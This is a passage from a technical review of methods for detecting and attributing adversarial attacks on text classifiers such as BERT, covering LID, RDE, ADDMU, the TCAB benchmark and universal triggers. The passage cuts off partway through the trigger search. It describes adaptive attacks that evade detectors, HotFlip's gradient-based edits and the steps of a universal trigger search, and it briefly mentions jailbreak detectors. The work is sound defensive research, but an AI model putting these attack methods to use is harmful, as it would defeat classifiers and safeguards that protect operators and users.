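If a text's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of the ratios of these distances to the largest are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their average is −0.59, and the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which is the negative reciprocal of that average, is about 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 instead, the average is −0.08 and the LID is about 12.5. A high LID means that the neighbours are all about equally far from the text.

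*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) applies this method from image classification to BERT. The paper describes a low LID as a sign of compact neighbours, but the formula uses only the ratios between the neighbours' distances. Neighbours at distances 10, 20, 30 and 40 give the same LID, 1.7, as neighbours at 1, 2, 3 and 4. LID therefore measures how the distances are distributed, and a text can be far from all training texts without having a high LID.

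Liu and colleagues computed the LID of each text at each of BERT's twelve layers, using the hidden state of the first token to represent the text. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate attacked from ordinary texts by these twelve numbers. The classifier learns from attacked examples which pattern of values is suspicious, so its success doesn't show that attacked texts have a higher LID in every layer.

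They built a second detector, MDRE, that measures isolation more directly. For each input, it finds the closest training text that the target model labels the same way, and records the distance. It does this in the representations of four language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, and trains a logistic regression on the four distances.

The tests covered three attacks: misspelling many words, a version of the genetic attack, and rephrasing the text by translating it into other languages and back. The texts came from IMDb and from MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives percent accuracy on equal numbers of attacked and ordinary texts. DISP is the detector that learns to mark altered tokens.

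| Detector | IMDb, letters | IMDb, words | IMDb, phrases | MultiNLI, letters | MultiNLI, words | MultiNLI, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISP | 89.4 | 77.1 | – | 75.0 | 61.4 | – |
| FGWS | – | 79.6 | – | – | 61.3 | – |
| LID | 91.4 | 84.1 | 90.9 | 73.3 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| MDRE | 91.9 | 75.6 | 95.1 | 70.2 | 63.2 | 68.1 |

The results on rephrased reviews are the most useful, because neither DISP nor FGWS covers an attack that rewrites whole phrases. On MultiNLI, though, LID often scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores partly to testing on sentences from different sources than the training sentences. Ordinary texts of an unfamiliar kind can also land where training texts are sparse, which limits every detector in this family.

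MDRE's distances remained informative in models the attack had not targeted. Using only BART, another pretrained language model, MDRE was 93.3% accurate on rephrased reviews and 89.5% accurate on misspelled ones. This may be partly because BART still classified 83% of the misspelled reviews correctly, so many of them probably lay among texts of their true class and far from texts with the wrong label BERT had given them.

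Yin and colleagues, by contrast, say LID didn't work well for them on text attacks, but give no figures. They were looking for detectors that need no training on attacked texts, so LID may be useful only when a classifier can learn which values indicate an attack.

### One dimension estimate per prompt

The choice of what counts as a point also matters. In *CURVALID*, Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried LID on adversarial prompts, which are meant to make a large language model produce harmful output. They found that estimates for individual tokens were not enough, because a token's neighbours are often stop words such as "the" and "of", which carry little of the prompt's meaning.

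They therefore represented each prompt by a single vector. To get it, they trained a small convolutional network to identify which of several collections an ordinary prompt came from, and took the numbers from its second-to-last layer. They then used a different estimate of dimensionality:

$$\text{PromptLID} = -k\cdot\frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k - w^k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours and $w^k$ is the distance to the furthest of them. For the distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the absolute value of the fraction is 2.5/1.5, or 1.67, close to the 1.69 from the earlier formula. Multiplying by $k$ changes the scale but not the ranking of prompts.

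Yung and colleagues report that this version does separate adversarial from ordinary prompts, and that their full system detects about 99% of adversarial ones. The system also measures how sharply the word vectors change direction from one word to the next, so the 99% can't be credited to PromptLID alone. Since the vectors come from a separate network, the system works without access to the language model it protects.

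### Residue in unused directions

Raina and Gales (2022) argue in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* that an attack has to change the few directions in the representation that decide the label, but also disturbs directions that the classifier's final step ignores. They call this disturbance "residue."

Their detector is a linear classifier with 769 parameters, one for each feature plus a constant, trained on ordinary texts and attacked versions of them. The next table shows its best F1 score in percent. "Gaussian distance" is a detector based on the same idea as the plain Gaussian above. The Twitter task is to recognise emotions, and the DBpedia task is to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories.

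| Dataset | Residue | FGWS | Gaussian distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 91 | 87 | 77 | 68 |
| Twitter | 84 | 76 | 77 | 67 |
| AG News | 95 | 89 | 78 | 69 |
| DBpedia | 80 | 82 | 78 | 67 |

Flagging every text would score 67%, so perplexity was nearly useless here. The comparison doesn't include RDE. The attacks could also change much of a text. On AG News, they could replace up to 40 words in items that average about 38, which must make detection easier.

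To locate the residue, Raina and Gales ranked the directions by how much the texts vary along them and kept only five at a time. The classifier was most accurate with the first few directions, while the detector did best with roughly the fifth to the tenth.

They then attacked the Twitter classifier artificially, by slightly shifting the vectors of its input words instead of replacing the words. This changed the label in 73% of cases, compared with 77% for synonym substitution, but left only about half as much residue. A real attacker can't make such small shifts, because every substitution jumps from one word's vector to another's, and the larger jump leaves more to detect. That would also explain why a detector trained on substitutions worked nearly as well on an attack that appends three words to the text, with an F1 of 81%.

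### The early-stopping shortcut

The region between two clusters contains few training texts, and the classifier is undecided there. Yin and colleagues object that, because most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, a detector that finds attacked texts in this region may be responding only to the undecided prediction.

Attacked texts that RDE detected had a small gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, while those it missed had a larger gap.

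They also tested a detector that ignores the representation and flags any text whose label the classifier is unsure of. Across four attacks and four datasets with BERT as the target, this detector had a higher AUC than RDE in 11 of 16 comparisons. Against TextFooler on AG News, for example, its AUC was 97.5% and RDE's was 97.0%. Much of RDE's success on ordinary attacks could therefore come from information already in the classifier's output.

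Similarly, Yoo and colleagues found that RDE became much worse at detecting BAE and the stricter version of TextFooler when they added failed attacks, which leave the label unchanged. Some failed attacks are nearly identical to the original text, so no detector could catch them all.

To remove the shortcut, Yin and colleagues made each attack continue until the classifier gave the wrong label a probability of at least 90%, or 70% on SNLI. They call the results far-boundary examples. In one, a football fan writes that the Steelers "still rock with six rings". Replacing "rock" with "trembles" changes the classifier's label, but its confidence is 57%. Replacing "still" with "again" as well raises the confidence to 95%.

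The extra confidence made attacks only a little harder. On SST-2, TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.1% to 94.8%, and its queries per text rose from 95 to 108. BAE's success rate on SNLI fell more, from 64.0% to 51.3%. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's average rating of how well the SST-2 texts preserved the original meaning fell only from 3.96 to 3.90.

The next table shows detection results for TextFooler's attacks on BERT. "Usual" attacks stop when the label changes, and "confident" ones continue until they reach the threshold. The first two columns give the percentage of attacks that RDE caught at a false positive rate of 10%, and the others give the AUC. "Confidence" is the detector that uses only the classifier's confidence.

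| Dataset | RDE caught, usual | RDE caught, confident | RDE AUC, usual | RDE AUC, confident | Confidence AUC, usual | Confidence AUC, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 62.9 | 31.9 | 86.5 | 81.5 | 88.0 | 81.9 |
| AG News | 96.0 | 71.9 | 97.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 |
| Yelp | 72.0 | 31.5 | 89.6 | 82.7 | 90.6 | 87.1 |
| SNLI | 46.3 | 43.1 | 81.0 | 79.6 | 83.6 | 75.1 |

On SST-2 and Yelp, RDE caught at most half as many attacks, even though its AUC fell by only five to seven points. That drop in detection would be a serious problem for an operator who relied on RDE.

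### Were the detectors worse than random?

Yin and colleagues say that existing methods do worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples. As evidence, they cite RDE's F1 scores on SST-2 and Yelp, which were between 30.8% and 47.9%. They put random guessing at 50%.

That 50% belongs to a different kind of guesser. Someone who flags texts by tossing a coin catches half the attacks, wrongly flags half the ordinary texts and gets an F1 of 50% on a balanced test. But the detectors had to keep their false positive rate at 10%. A random score under the same rule would catch 10% of the attacks, which gives

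$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.1 + 0.1} \approx 16.7\%$$

RDE became much weaker in that comparison, but the claim that it was worse than random is wrong. Its lowest score, 30.8%, means that it caught 20% of the attacks, twice as many as random scoring would. Its AUC values on the same tests range from 72.6% to 85.2%, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

Two other results from the same experiments do reach chance level. On SNLI, the detector based only on confidence caught 10.2% of the confident Pruthi attacks. When the target was a BiLSTM instead of BERT, RDE had an F1 of 15.6% against TextFooler on SST-2, while FGWS had 86.2%. These were standard attacks, which stopped at the first change of label, so early stopping doesn't explain the failure. RDE's assumptions about the representation may not suit a BiLSTM.

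The test also didn't remove the shortcut completely. Yin and colleagues chose the thresholds so that attacked and ordinary texts had about the same average confidence, but two distributions with the same average can still differ. Suppose the classifier is 99% confident on nine ordinary texts, 55% confident on a tenth, and 94.6% confident on every attacked text. Both averages are 94.6%, but the attacked text has the lower confidence in nine out of ten comparisons, so confidence alone has an AUC of 90%. Something like this probably happened on AG News, where confidence alone still had an AUC of 91.5%.

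The representation seems to contain some evidence of an attack beyond what the model's confidence provides, but how much depends on the task. On confident attacks against BERT, RDE had the higher AUC in eight of 16 comparisons and the lower in six, with two ties. It was ahead in all four tests on SNLI, by as much as 11 points against BAE, but behind or level in all four on Yelp.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

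A classifier can give a label a high probability and still switch to another after a small disturbance. ADDMU, the detector that Yin and colleagues propose, tests for this by disturbing first the model and then the text.

Model uncertainty measures how much the prediction varies when parts of the network are missing. ADDMU runs the same text ten times, each time switching off a random 20% of the network's internal values, a technique called dropout that developers normally use only in training. It then averages the variance of the label probabilities:

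$$MU(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{j=1}^{N_m}(p_{ij}-\bar{p}_i)^2$$

$L$ is the number of labels, $N_m$ is the number of runs, $p_{ij}$ is the probability of label $i$ in run $j$, and $\bar{p}_i$ is its average.

Data uncertainty measures how far the predicted label loses support when words are missing. ADDMU makes 100 copies of the text, masking between 10% and 40% of the tokens at random, and averages the probability that the model takes away from its original label $y$:

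$$DU(x) = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{i=1}^{N_d}\big(1-p_y(x_i)\big)$$

Word-removal scores test the same dependence one word at a time.

The two measures have different scales, so ADDMU converts each into a p-value, the share of ordinary texts that have a value at least as high. It combines the p-values $q_m$ and $q_d$ by Fisher's method:

$$T = -2\,(\ln q_m + \ln q_d)$$

If a text is ordinary and the two measures are independent, $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. Suppose 8% of ordinary texts have a model uncertainty at least as high as the text in question, and 6% have a data uncertainty at least as high. Neither value is very unusual alone, but together they give a $T$ of 10.7, which only about 3% of ordinary texts would reach.

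The two measures are probably not fully independent, because both come from the same model and text. This matters little for detection, because a threshold chosen on ordinary texts gives the intended false positive rate whether or not the 3% is exact.

The next table shows the percentage of confident TextFooler attacks caught at a false positive rate of 10%, with BERT as the target.

| Dataset | RDE | Model uncertainty | Data uncertainty | ADDMU |
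|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 31.9 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| AG News | 71.9 | 90.7 | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| Yelp | 31.5 | 70.7 | 70.1 | 72.8 |
| SNLI | 43.1 | 60.2 | 31.6 | 53.6 |

Measuring uncertainty accounts for most of the improvement over RDE, and combining the two measures adds a few points. On SNLI, adding data uncertainty makes detection worse. The attacked sentences there average only about eight words, so masking a single word can easily remove the one a correct answer depends on.

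Yin and colleagues report that, across all tests, ADDMU's AUC was 3.6 points higher than earlier methods' on usual attacks and 6.0 points higher on confident ones. They also say it keeps more than 90% of its performance when attacks become confident. This is true of its AUC on BERT, but the share of TextFooler attacks it caught on SNLI fell from 68.9% to 53.6%.

ADDMU runs the target model at least 110 times for most texts, and the operator must be able to switch on dropout, which a rented online service may not allow. ADDMU also needs about 100 attacked texts for tuning, whereas RDE needs none.

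Masking can also improve density estimation. When Yin and colleagues averaged RDE's score over randomly masked copies of each text, the share of confident TextFooler attacks that RDE detected on Yelp rose from 31.5% to 61.5%. But when RoBERTa was the target model, the same change lowered the detection rate for ordinary TextFooler attacks on AG News from 90.6% to 61.7%.

Some of the texts that ADDMU missed were not adversarial examples, because the attack had changed their meaning. Yin and colleagues had people relabel attacked reviews. For BAE attacks on SST-2, the sentiment had changed in 59.7% of the reviews that ADDMU missed, compared with 13.6% of those it caught. In one case, "a bright sheen" had become "a bad sheen". That is an ordinary negative remark, so the classifier's new answer is correct. The changed text should also lie among other negative remarks, so a detector that looks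 for texts in sparse regions is unlikely to flag it.

### Attackers who take the detector into account

An attacker who knows that a detector looks for texts between clusters can keep editing until the text lies deeper in the wrong cluster. To test this, Yoo and colleagues made continued versions of TextFooler and PWWS, which stop only when the classifier is more than 90% confident in the wrong label. FGWS detected these versions more easily than the usual ones.

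On IMDb, RDE's AUC fell by about three points when the target model was BERT and by about five when it was RoBERTa. In the same tests, the perplexity detector gained two to six points and FGWS gained one to three. For PWWS attacks on RoBERTa, FGWS overtook RDE, scoring 95.3% to RDE's 92.0%.

The defender can recover part of the loss by making the classifier less certain about attacked texts. Yoo and colleagues did this by briefly retraining it on 80 such texts, which they assumed had already been caught. This raised RDE's AUC by one to three points and barely changed the classifier's accuracy.

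An attacker with full access to the model could search directly for edits that RDE scores as probable. Yoo and colleagues approximated this with attacks that continued to 99% confidence. These evaded RDE, but the texts had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals. The ratings that Yin and colleagues collected hardly changed, but those attacks used a threshold of 90% or less. Attacks seem to degrade the text only slightly at first, and more as the required confidence rises.

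In another test, Raina and Gales had their attacker reject any substitution that set off the residue detector. The share of texts whose label changed fell from 70% to 19% on IMDb reviews and from 65% to 16% on AG News, so the detector limited the attack even when the attacker knew about it. However, the test used one simple way of avoiding a fixed detector, and a more thorough search might find edits that this one missed.

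These results favour combining traces. An attacker who stops early leaves a text in a sparse region with an uncertain prediction, while one who continues usually has to replace more words, which makes the attack easier to detect by frequency or perplexity. Fisher's method could combine these scores as it does the two uncertainties, because it needs only a p-value from each. Flagging a text whenever any one detector does is riskier, because two detectors that each wrongly flag 10% of ordinary texts can together wrongly flag up to 20%. Each would then need a stricter threshold and would catch fewer attacks.

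The trade-off also depends on where an attack gets its words. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, requiring attacks to reach high confidence made FGWS better at detecting TextFooler on all four datasets, but worse on three of them at detecting BAE, which takes its words from BERT. On SST-2, RDE's AUC against BAE fell from 79.3% to 72.5% and that of FGWS from 64.2% to 57.1%, so the requirement weakened both traces. Perplexity's AUC rose from 66.2% to 70.5%, and ADDMU's from 82.3% to 84.6%. The continued attacks did not penalise rare or improbable words. An attacker facing a combined detector would have a reason to avoid such words, but neither study tested that case.

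## Identifying which attack produced a text

Most detectors report only whether a text was attacked. When Rusert asked people to judge suspicious texts, for example, each text came with the detector's verdict of "Attack" or "No attack". That verdict is enough to block a text, but a defender who wants to know who is behind a series of attacks also needs to know which method produced them.

*Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Xie, Brophy and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for identifying which attack produced a text. If many accounts on a social network use the same attack, they may belong to one coordinated campaign. If a text matches no known attack, its author may have more skill and resources than someone running a public toolkit.

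Both inferences are weak on their own. The more popular a method is, the less it reveals about its user, and this research assumes that many attackers choose whatever software is convenient. If eleven attacks were equally popular, two unrelated attackers would use the same one one time in eleven. If half of all attackers used TextFooler, at least a quarter of unrelated pairs would match. As for skill, *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021), a study of attacks on image classifiers, cites Guitton and Korzak's 2013 argument that a cyberattack's sophistication does not necessarily show who carried it out. The study treats the method as one clue to combine with others, such as the attacker's infrastructure and intent.

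Identification can also harm people who alter text for good reasons. Xie and colleagues warn that tools for studying spammers could reveal information about dissidents trying to evade surveillance.

### Four different tasks

The misspelled review "the acting is aateurish" shows what a defender might ask about a text.

| Task | Possible answers | Correct answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the attack | Attacked or ordinary | Attacked |
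| Naming the attack | One attack from a fixed list, or "ordinary" | DeepWordBug |
| Locating the edits | Yes or no for each word | Only the fourth word |
| Inferring the attacker's access and constraints | One answer for each property | Uses output probabilities, edits letters, applies no linguistic constraints |

Researchers mostly score these tasks by balanced accuracy, which gives every class the same weight however many texts it contains:

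$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{correctly labelled texts of class } k}{\text{all texts of class } k}$$

With two classes, guessing gives 50%. With eleven attacks and a class for ordinary text, it gives 8.3%.

### Inferring access, edit type and constraints

Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021), in *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, tried to infer from a single attacked text whether the attacker had access to the target model, whether the attack edited letters or whole words, and whether it used linguistic constraints to keep the text coherent. They ran eleven attacks against classifiers built on the pretrained language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and recorded the mean and variance of the activations in each layer of the target model. They then used logistic regression to predict each property of the attack from these statistics.

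Average accuracy was 74% for access, 75% for edit type and 78% for linguistic constraints. Activations outperformed a BERT representation of the text in almost every setting, with the largest advantage for access and the smallest for edit type.

The 75% is hard to interpret because the paper's table of attacks has two questionable labels. It lists the Pruthi attack as word-level, although that attack edits letters inside words. It also lists TextBugger as word-level, although the paper's own rule classes attacks that edit both letters and words as character-level. If the experiment used these labels, a classifier that recognised letter edits perfectly would be marked wrong on both attacks. It would match the table's labels for all three character-level attacks but only six of the eight word-level ones. With equal numbers of texts from each attack, its balanced accuracy would be 87.5%. The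 error may be only in the printed table, but two later descriptions of these attacks repeat the label for Pruthi.

The labels for access have a similar problem. In the paper's text, attacks that need the model's output probabilities count as having access, but the table lists DeepWordBug, Pruthi, Genetic and two of Genetic's variants as having none. Asthana and colleagues later classified all five as using some information about the target model. The table's labels leave HotFlip and TextBugger as the only attacks with access, so a classifier could score well by recognising the traces of those two. The experiment did not test the classifier on attacks missing from its training data, where knowing an attacker's access would help most.

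Accuracy fell greatly when Xie and colleagues trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. Classifiers using BERT's representation scored between 54% and 63%. Those using activations, which had done better within a single dataset, scored between 50% and 55%. The activations therefore seem to reflect the model's particular task as much as the attack, and an operator would need attacked examples from their own setting.

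### Locating the edits

The same study compared two ways of finding the edited words. One trains a logistic regression on BERT's representation of each token, which depends on the surrounding words. It flags a word if the regression classifies any of the word's tokens as edited.

The other uses the target model's activations, which describe the whole text and can't be assigned to single words. It works in four steps:

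1. Train a classifier to separate attacked texts from ordinary ones by their activations.
2. Use LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a classifier's output, to score every word's contribution to the "attacked" verdict.
3. Sort the words by score, with the highest first.
4. Go down the list until a score is no more than a tenth of the one before it, and flag the words above that point.

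If the scores are 0.50, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01, the procedure flags only the first two words, because the third score is less than a tenth of the second.

The F1 score, averaged over edited and unedited words, was 0.74 for the BERT method, 0.63 for the activation method and 0.53 for random guessing. The activation method wrongly flagged fewer unedited words but missed more edits, because its classifier can recognise an attacked text from a single edited word. The BERT method tended to flag whole stretches of text. In "hateful and dorky", changed from "vile and tacky", it also flagged the unedited "and".

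BERT's tokenizer undid some edits before the text reached the model. For example, it turned the accented "îs" back into "is", which removed the evidence of a look-alike attack. Both methods did poorly on tweets full of user names and links. On unfamiliar datasets, the BERT method's F1 fell only to 0.69, while the activation method's fell to 0.28, far below random guessing.

### Building the benchmark

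Naming attacks requires many examples of each. The benchmark TCAB supplies them, and its construction affects what the results mean:

1. Take six English datasets. Three express sentiment (tweets about climate change, IMDb reviews and the shorter SST-2 reviews), and three contain abuse (Wikipedia discussion pages, tweets from Hatebase and comments on news sites).
2. Train BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on each dataset, which gives 18 target models.
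3. Attack the test texts that each model classifies correctly, using twelve ready-made attack programs with at most 500 queries per text. In the abuse datasets, attack only abusive texts.
4. Keep every attack that changes the model's label.
5. Add unaltered texts drawn at random from the same test sets.
6. Divide everything into training, validation and test sets, keeping all versions of one original text together.

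The last step stops a classifier from recognising a review it has already seen in another version. The twelve programs come from two toolkits, TextAttack and OpenAttack. Both include a version of TextBugger, and the naming task treats the two versions as one attack, which leaves eleven. Success rates ranged from zero for IGA (a variant of Genetic) on IMDb to 99% for DeepWordBug on news comments, so the researchers repeated examples of the rarer attacks to balance the classes.

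Two papers from 2022 describe the benchmark and use different classifiers. Xie and colleagues counted 1,539,881 successful attacks in January, while Asthana and colleagues counted 1,504,607 in October, along with 909,987 unaltered texts.

### What the features contribute

Both papers describe each text by a BERT representation and three groups of features. Text features are simple counts, such as the number of words, accented characters and words with a capital letter in the middle, like DeepWordBug's "dissatAsfied". Language-model features include each token's probability and rank under RoBERTa and the text's perplexity under GPT-2. Target-model features include the classifier's output probabilities, activations and gradients. The papers summarize many of these features over the beginning, middle and end of the text as well as over the whole.

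The following table shows what each group added in January, when Xie and colleagues predicted with an ensemble of decision trees. The figures are percentages, averaged here over their 18 combinations of dataset and target model.

| Features | Detecting an attack | Naming the attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT representation only | 74.3 | 30.1 |
| With text features | 80.8 | 50.9 |
| With language-model features too | 83.9 | 53.4 |
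| With target-model features too | 88.7 | 57.3 |

Simple counts improved identification of the attack by 21 points, much more than they improved detection. Several attacks can make a text improbable, but few add accents or put capitals inside words. These gains depend on the order in which the feature groups were added, because a group's gain doesn't include the effect of information that an earlier group already supplied.

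In October, Asthana and colleagues trained the BERT representation for each task instead of using the standard one. Their best classifiers averaged 91.7% for detecting attacks and 66.7% for naming them. The trained BERT model alone averaged about 60% for naming, so the three groups of features added about seven points. Naming results ranged from 49% for attacks on the BERT classifier of Wikipedia comments to 80% for attacks on the RoBERTa classifier of climate tweets. The climate tweets average 17 words and the Wikipedia comments 68, so attacks aren't always harder to name in shorter texts.

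Detection on the abuse datasets may have been too easy. Every attacked comment was originally abusive, but the unattacked comments came from the whole test set, and only 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments are abusive. According to the benchmark's annotators, 81.2% of attacked Wikipedia comments still looked abusive. A program that only flagged abusive comments would catch about 81% of the attacks and wrongly flag about 10% of the unattacked comments, a balanced accuracy of about 86%, without looking for traces of an attack. The best detectors scored between 90.7% and 92.8% on this dataset. This shortcut does not help tell the attacks apart, because all of them started from abusive comments.

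### Which attacks look alike

Only the January paper analyses which attacks its classifier confused. VIPER was easy to detect and identify, as its accented characters would suggest. The other character-level attacks were mostly harder to tell apart than word-level ones. The classifier also tended to confuse Genetic with HotFlip, although the paper's table lists Genetic as editing words and HotFlip as editing letters.

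The software may explain that confusion better than the attacks do. Genetic and HotFlip both came from OpenAttack, whose versions of attacks make distinctive changes to a text. In one sample text beginning "YOu moron, do not", the OpenAttack version of TextBugger changed "YOu" to "You" and put a space before the comma. The TextAttack version changed only "moron", to "moon". OpenAttack's four programs also altered more words on average than any of TextAttack's. A classifier given counts of capitals and spaces could learn to identify which toolkit produced a text, then choose among that toolkit's attacks.

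Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation. A toolkit's mark would help a defender as long as attackers use the packaged software unchanged. An attacker could remove the mark by restoring the original capitals and spacing. Running the same attack from both toolkits would show how much of the accuracy depends on such marks. The benchmark contains one suitable pair, the two versions of TextBugger, but the naming task treats them as one attack.

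Xie and colleagues expect it to be easier to identify the attack when a defender has several messages from one account. Suppose a classifier identifies the attack correctly in two out of three messages, its errors are independent, and the account always uses the same attack. Given nine messages, the classifier would be right on more than half of them about 86% of the time. But real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a classifier regularly mistakes Genetic for HotFlip, it will repeat the mistake on more messages from the same account.

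### New target models and new attacks

The January paper also has the only tests on unfamiliar models and attacks. When the classifier was trained on attacks against two target models and tested on attacks against the third, detection averaged 87% and naming the attack averaged 57%. These are close to the averages of 89% and 57% when training included attacks against the same target model. The comparison slightly favours the unfamiliar case, since training on attacks against two models probably gave the classifier more examples.

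New attacks were harder to detect, but the detector still often caught them. Xie and colleagues left one attack out of the training data at a time and tested whether the detector could separate it from ordinary text. The table gives the decision trees' balanced accuracy, in percent, on attacks against RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Pruthi left out | FasterGenetic left out | VIPER left out |
|---|---|---|---|
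| Climate tweets | 80.7 | 84.6 | 82.9 |
| IMDb | 69.3 | 82.6 | 87.4 |
| SST-2 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| Wikipedia | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.9 |
| Hatebase | 98.3 | 98.0 | 95.2 |
| News comments | 80.6 | 81.5 | 66.1 |

The average is 86%. Some of the attacks left out of the training data were similar to attacks in it. FasterGenetic is a variant of Genetic, and DeepWordBug makes letter edits much like Pruthi's. VIPER is the most distinctive of the three, and its results range from 66.1% to 95.2%.

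This experiment tests whether a detector can flag a new attack, but not whether it can identify the attack as new. In the naming task, the classifier must choose from a fixed list of known attacks, so it has to give an unfamiliar attack the name of a familiar one. A defender could then wrongly conclude that a capable attacker's own method was a public program. Dotter and colleagues also left an "unknown" class out of their image experiments, but recommended one for future work.

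### Whether the attacked texts kept their meaning

The benchmark keeps an attack if the classifier's label changes, even when a person would change the label too, as when "enthusiastic" replaces "amateurish". In the human check described earlier, 67.6% of the rated texts kept their original label. The share was 48.3% for climate tweets, 50.7% for SST-2 and 52.4% for IMDb, but between 80.7% and 81.3% for the three abuse datasets. An abusive comment often contains several insults, so it can stay abusive after an attack alters one.

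The next table shows the percentage of labels that survived five of the attacks.

| Attack | SST-2 | IMDb | News comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31 | 45 | 74 |
| TextFooler | 43 | 41 | 80 |
| Pruthi | 61 | 50 | 79 |
| DeepWordBug | 58 | 80 | 84 |
| VIPER | 54 | 35 | 80 |

BAE's low figure on SST-2 is plausible because a word that fits the context can easily have the opposite meaning. In one SST-2 review, BAE changed "never manages" to "still manages".

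The figures for letter edits are harder to believe. VIPER swaps characters for look-alikes, which should rarely turn praise into criticism, yet only 35% of the IMDb texts it altered kept their labels. Pruthi and colleagues found that 48 of 50 reviews kept their sentiment after their own attack, compared with 61% and 50% here. The scoring method may explain part of the gap. Annotators rated each text from 1 to 5, and a positive or negative text with a median rating of exactly 3 counted as having lost its label. The researchers report no ratings of unaltered texts, so some of the lost labels may come from reviews that were unclear before the attack. Each IMDb figure is also based on only about 45 texts, so its margin of error is up to 15 points.

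Even if the true losses are smaller, many texts in the benchmark are not adversarial examples by the usual definition. This matters little for identifying the attack, because one of Genetic's variants did produce "the acting is enthusiastic" and that attack's name is the correct answer. It matters more for a filter, because the classifier correctly labels that sentence positive, so flagging it would not prevent an error.

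A detector doesn't have the original text, so it can't compare the two meanings directly, but it could still detect a change of meaning that makes a sentence inconsistent. One SST-2 review says that the film leaves viewers "touched and amused" at times "but nevertheless dissatisfied". BAE changed the last word to "satisfied", which doesn't fit "but nevertheless". "The acting is enthusiastic" contains no such contradiction, but the classifier's confidence in that sentence was only 62.3%, and such low confidence might reveal the attack.

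The detection results suggest that detectors don't mainly learn to spot changed meaning. With the best classifier in each case, the October results average 92.5% for sentiment and 91.1% for abuse, although far more of the sentiment texts had lost their label. This comparison is less certain because the detectors may have used a shortcut on the abuse datasets. Separate evidence comes from Yin and colleagues, whose detector ADDMU missed attacks more often when the sentiment had really changed.

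A more direct test would compare detection rates for texts that kept their label and texts that lost it, and the 5,581 rated texts would be enough for a first attempt. Asthana and colleagues say that a version of the benchmark with only human-verified attacks would be useful but much more expensive. They spent about $3,200 on ratings, or about 57 cents per text, so checking all 1.5 million attacks would cost roughly $860,000.

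### Related work since 2022

There appears to be little work from 2025 and 2026 on identifying which attack produced a text. Research on large language models usually uses the word "attribution" for a different task. *PIShield* (2025), a detector of malicious instructions hidden in prompts, describes attribution-based defences as methods that trace a model's output back to the text responsible for it. Its examples are TracLLM, which searches long inputs for such text, and PromptLocate, which finds injected instructions. Both are closer to locating edits than to identifying an attack, and both are used after a detector has flagged an input.

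*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) finds that a language model's early layers separate ordinary prompts from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. This detects jailbreaks but does not identify which attack produced them, and the experiments do not include strings found by automated optimisation. For classifiers, *Alert-ME* (2023) locates replaced words by combining word frequency with an explanation of the classifier's prediction and a model-based check. It also reports 87% accuracy against an attack new to the system.

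Dotter and colleagues trained a network to distinguish three attacks on images. It was right for 50% to 78% of small colour photographs, compared with 33% for guessing. It could also identify which of three image classifiers an attacker had used to compute the changes, but it was less reliable at recovering the attack's settings. Asthana and colleagues propose inferring which model a text attack was aimed at, but they report no results for this task. Xie and colleagues expect short texts to be harder to attribute than images, because an attack usually changes only a few words but can change many pixels.

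## What successful attacks reveal about training data

An attack tuned to one text may exploit something peculiar to that text. If the same edit works on thousands of texts, it must exploit a general pattern in the model, which may well have come from the training data.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes universal triggers, which are short sequences of words that push a model towards a chosen label when an attacker adds them to any input. On single-sentence film reviews, putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews lowered a BiLSTM's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Putting "comedy comedy blutarsky" in front of negative reviews lowered it from 86.6% to 23.6%. The researchers excluded sentiment words from the search because a word like "amazing" could change a review's meaning for a person too.

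### How the search finds a trigger

Testing every possible word on every text would take far too many queries. The search therefore relies on an approximation from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*. For a change from letter $a$ to letter $b$ at one position, they estimate the effect on the model's loss $J$, which is high when the correct label gets a low probability:

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

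Here $x^{(a)}$ and $x^{(b)}$ are the input entries that mark the two letters. One run of the model and one gradient calculation give these derivatives for all letters and positions, so the attack can rank every replacement at once. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the model's label for a news item from "world" with 57% confidence to "science and technology" with 95%.

Wallace and colleagues apply the same idea to whole words and many texts:

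1. Put a neutral sequence such as "the the the" in front of every text in a batch.
2. Compute the average gradient $g$ of the loss for the label that the attacker wants.
3. At each trigger position, score every word in the vocabulary by $(e' - e)\cdot g$, where $e$ is the vector of the current word and $e'$ that of the candidate. The lowest score promises the largest fall in loss.
4. Test the best candidates on the batch, keep the most effective, and repeat with new batches until the trigger stops changing.

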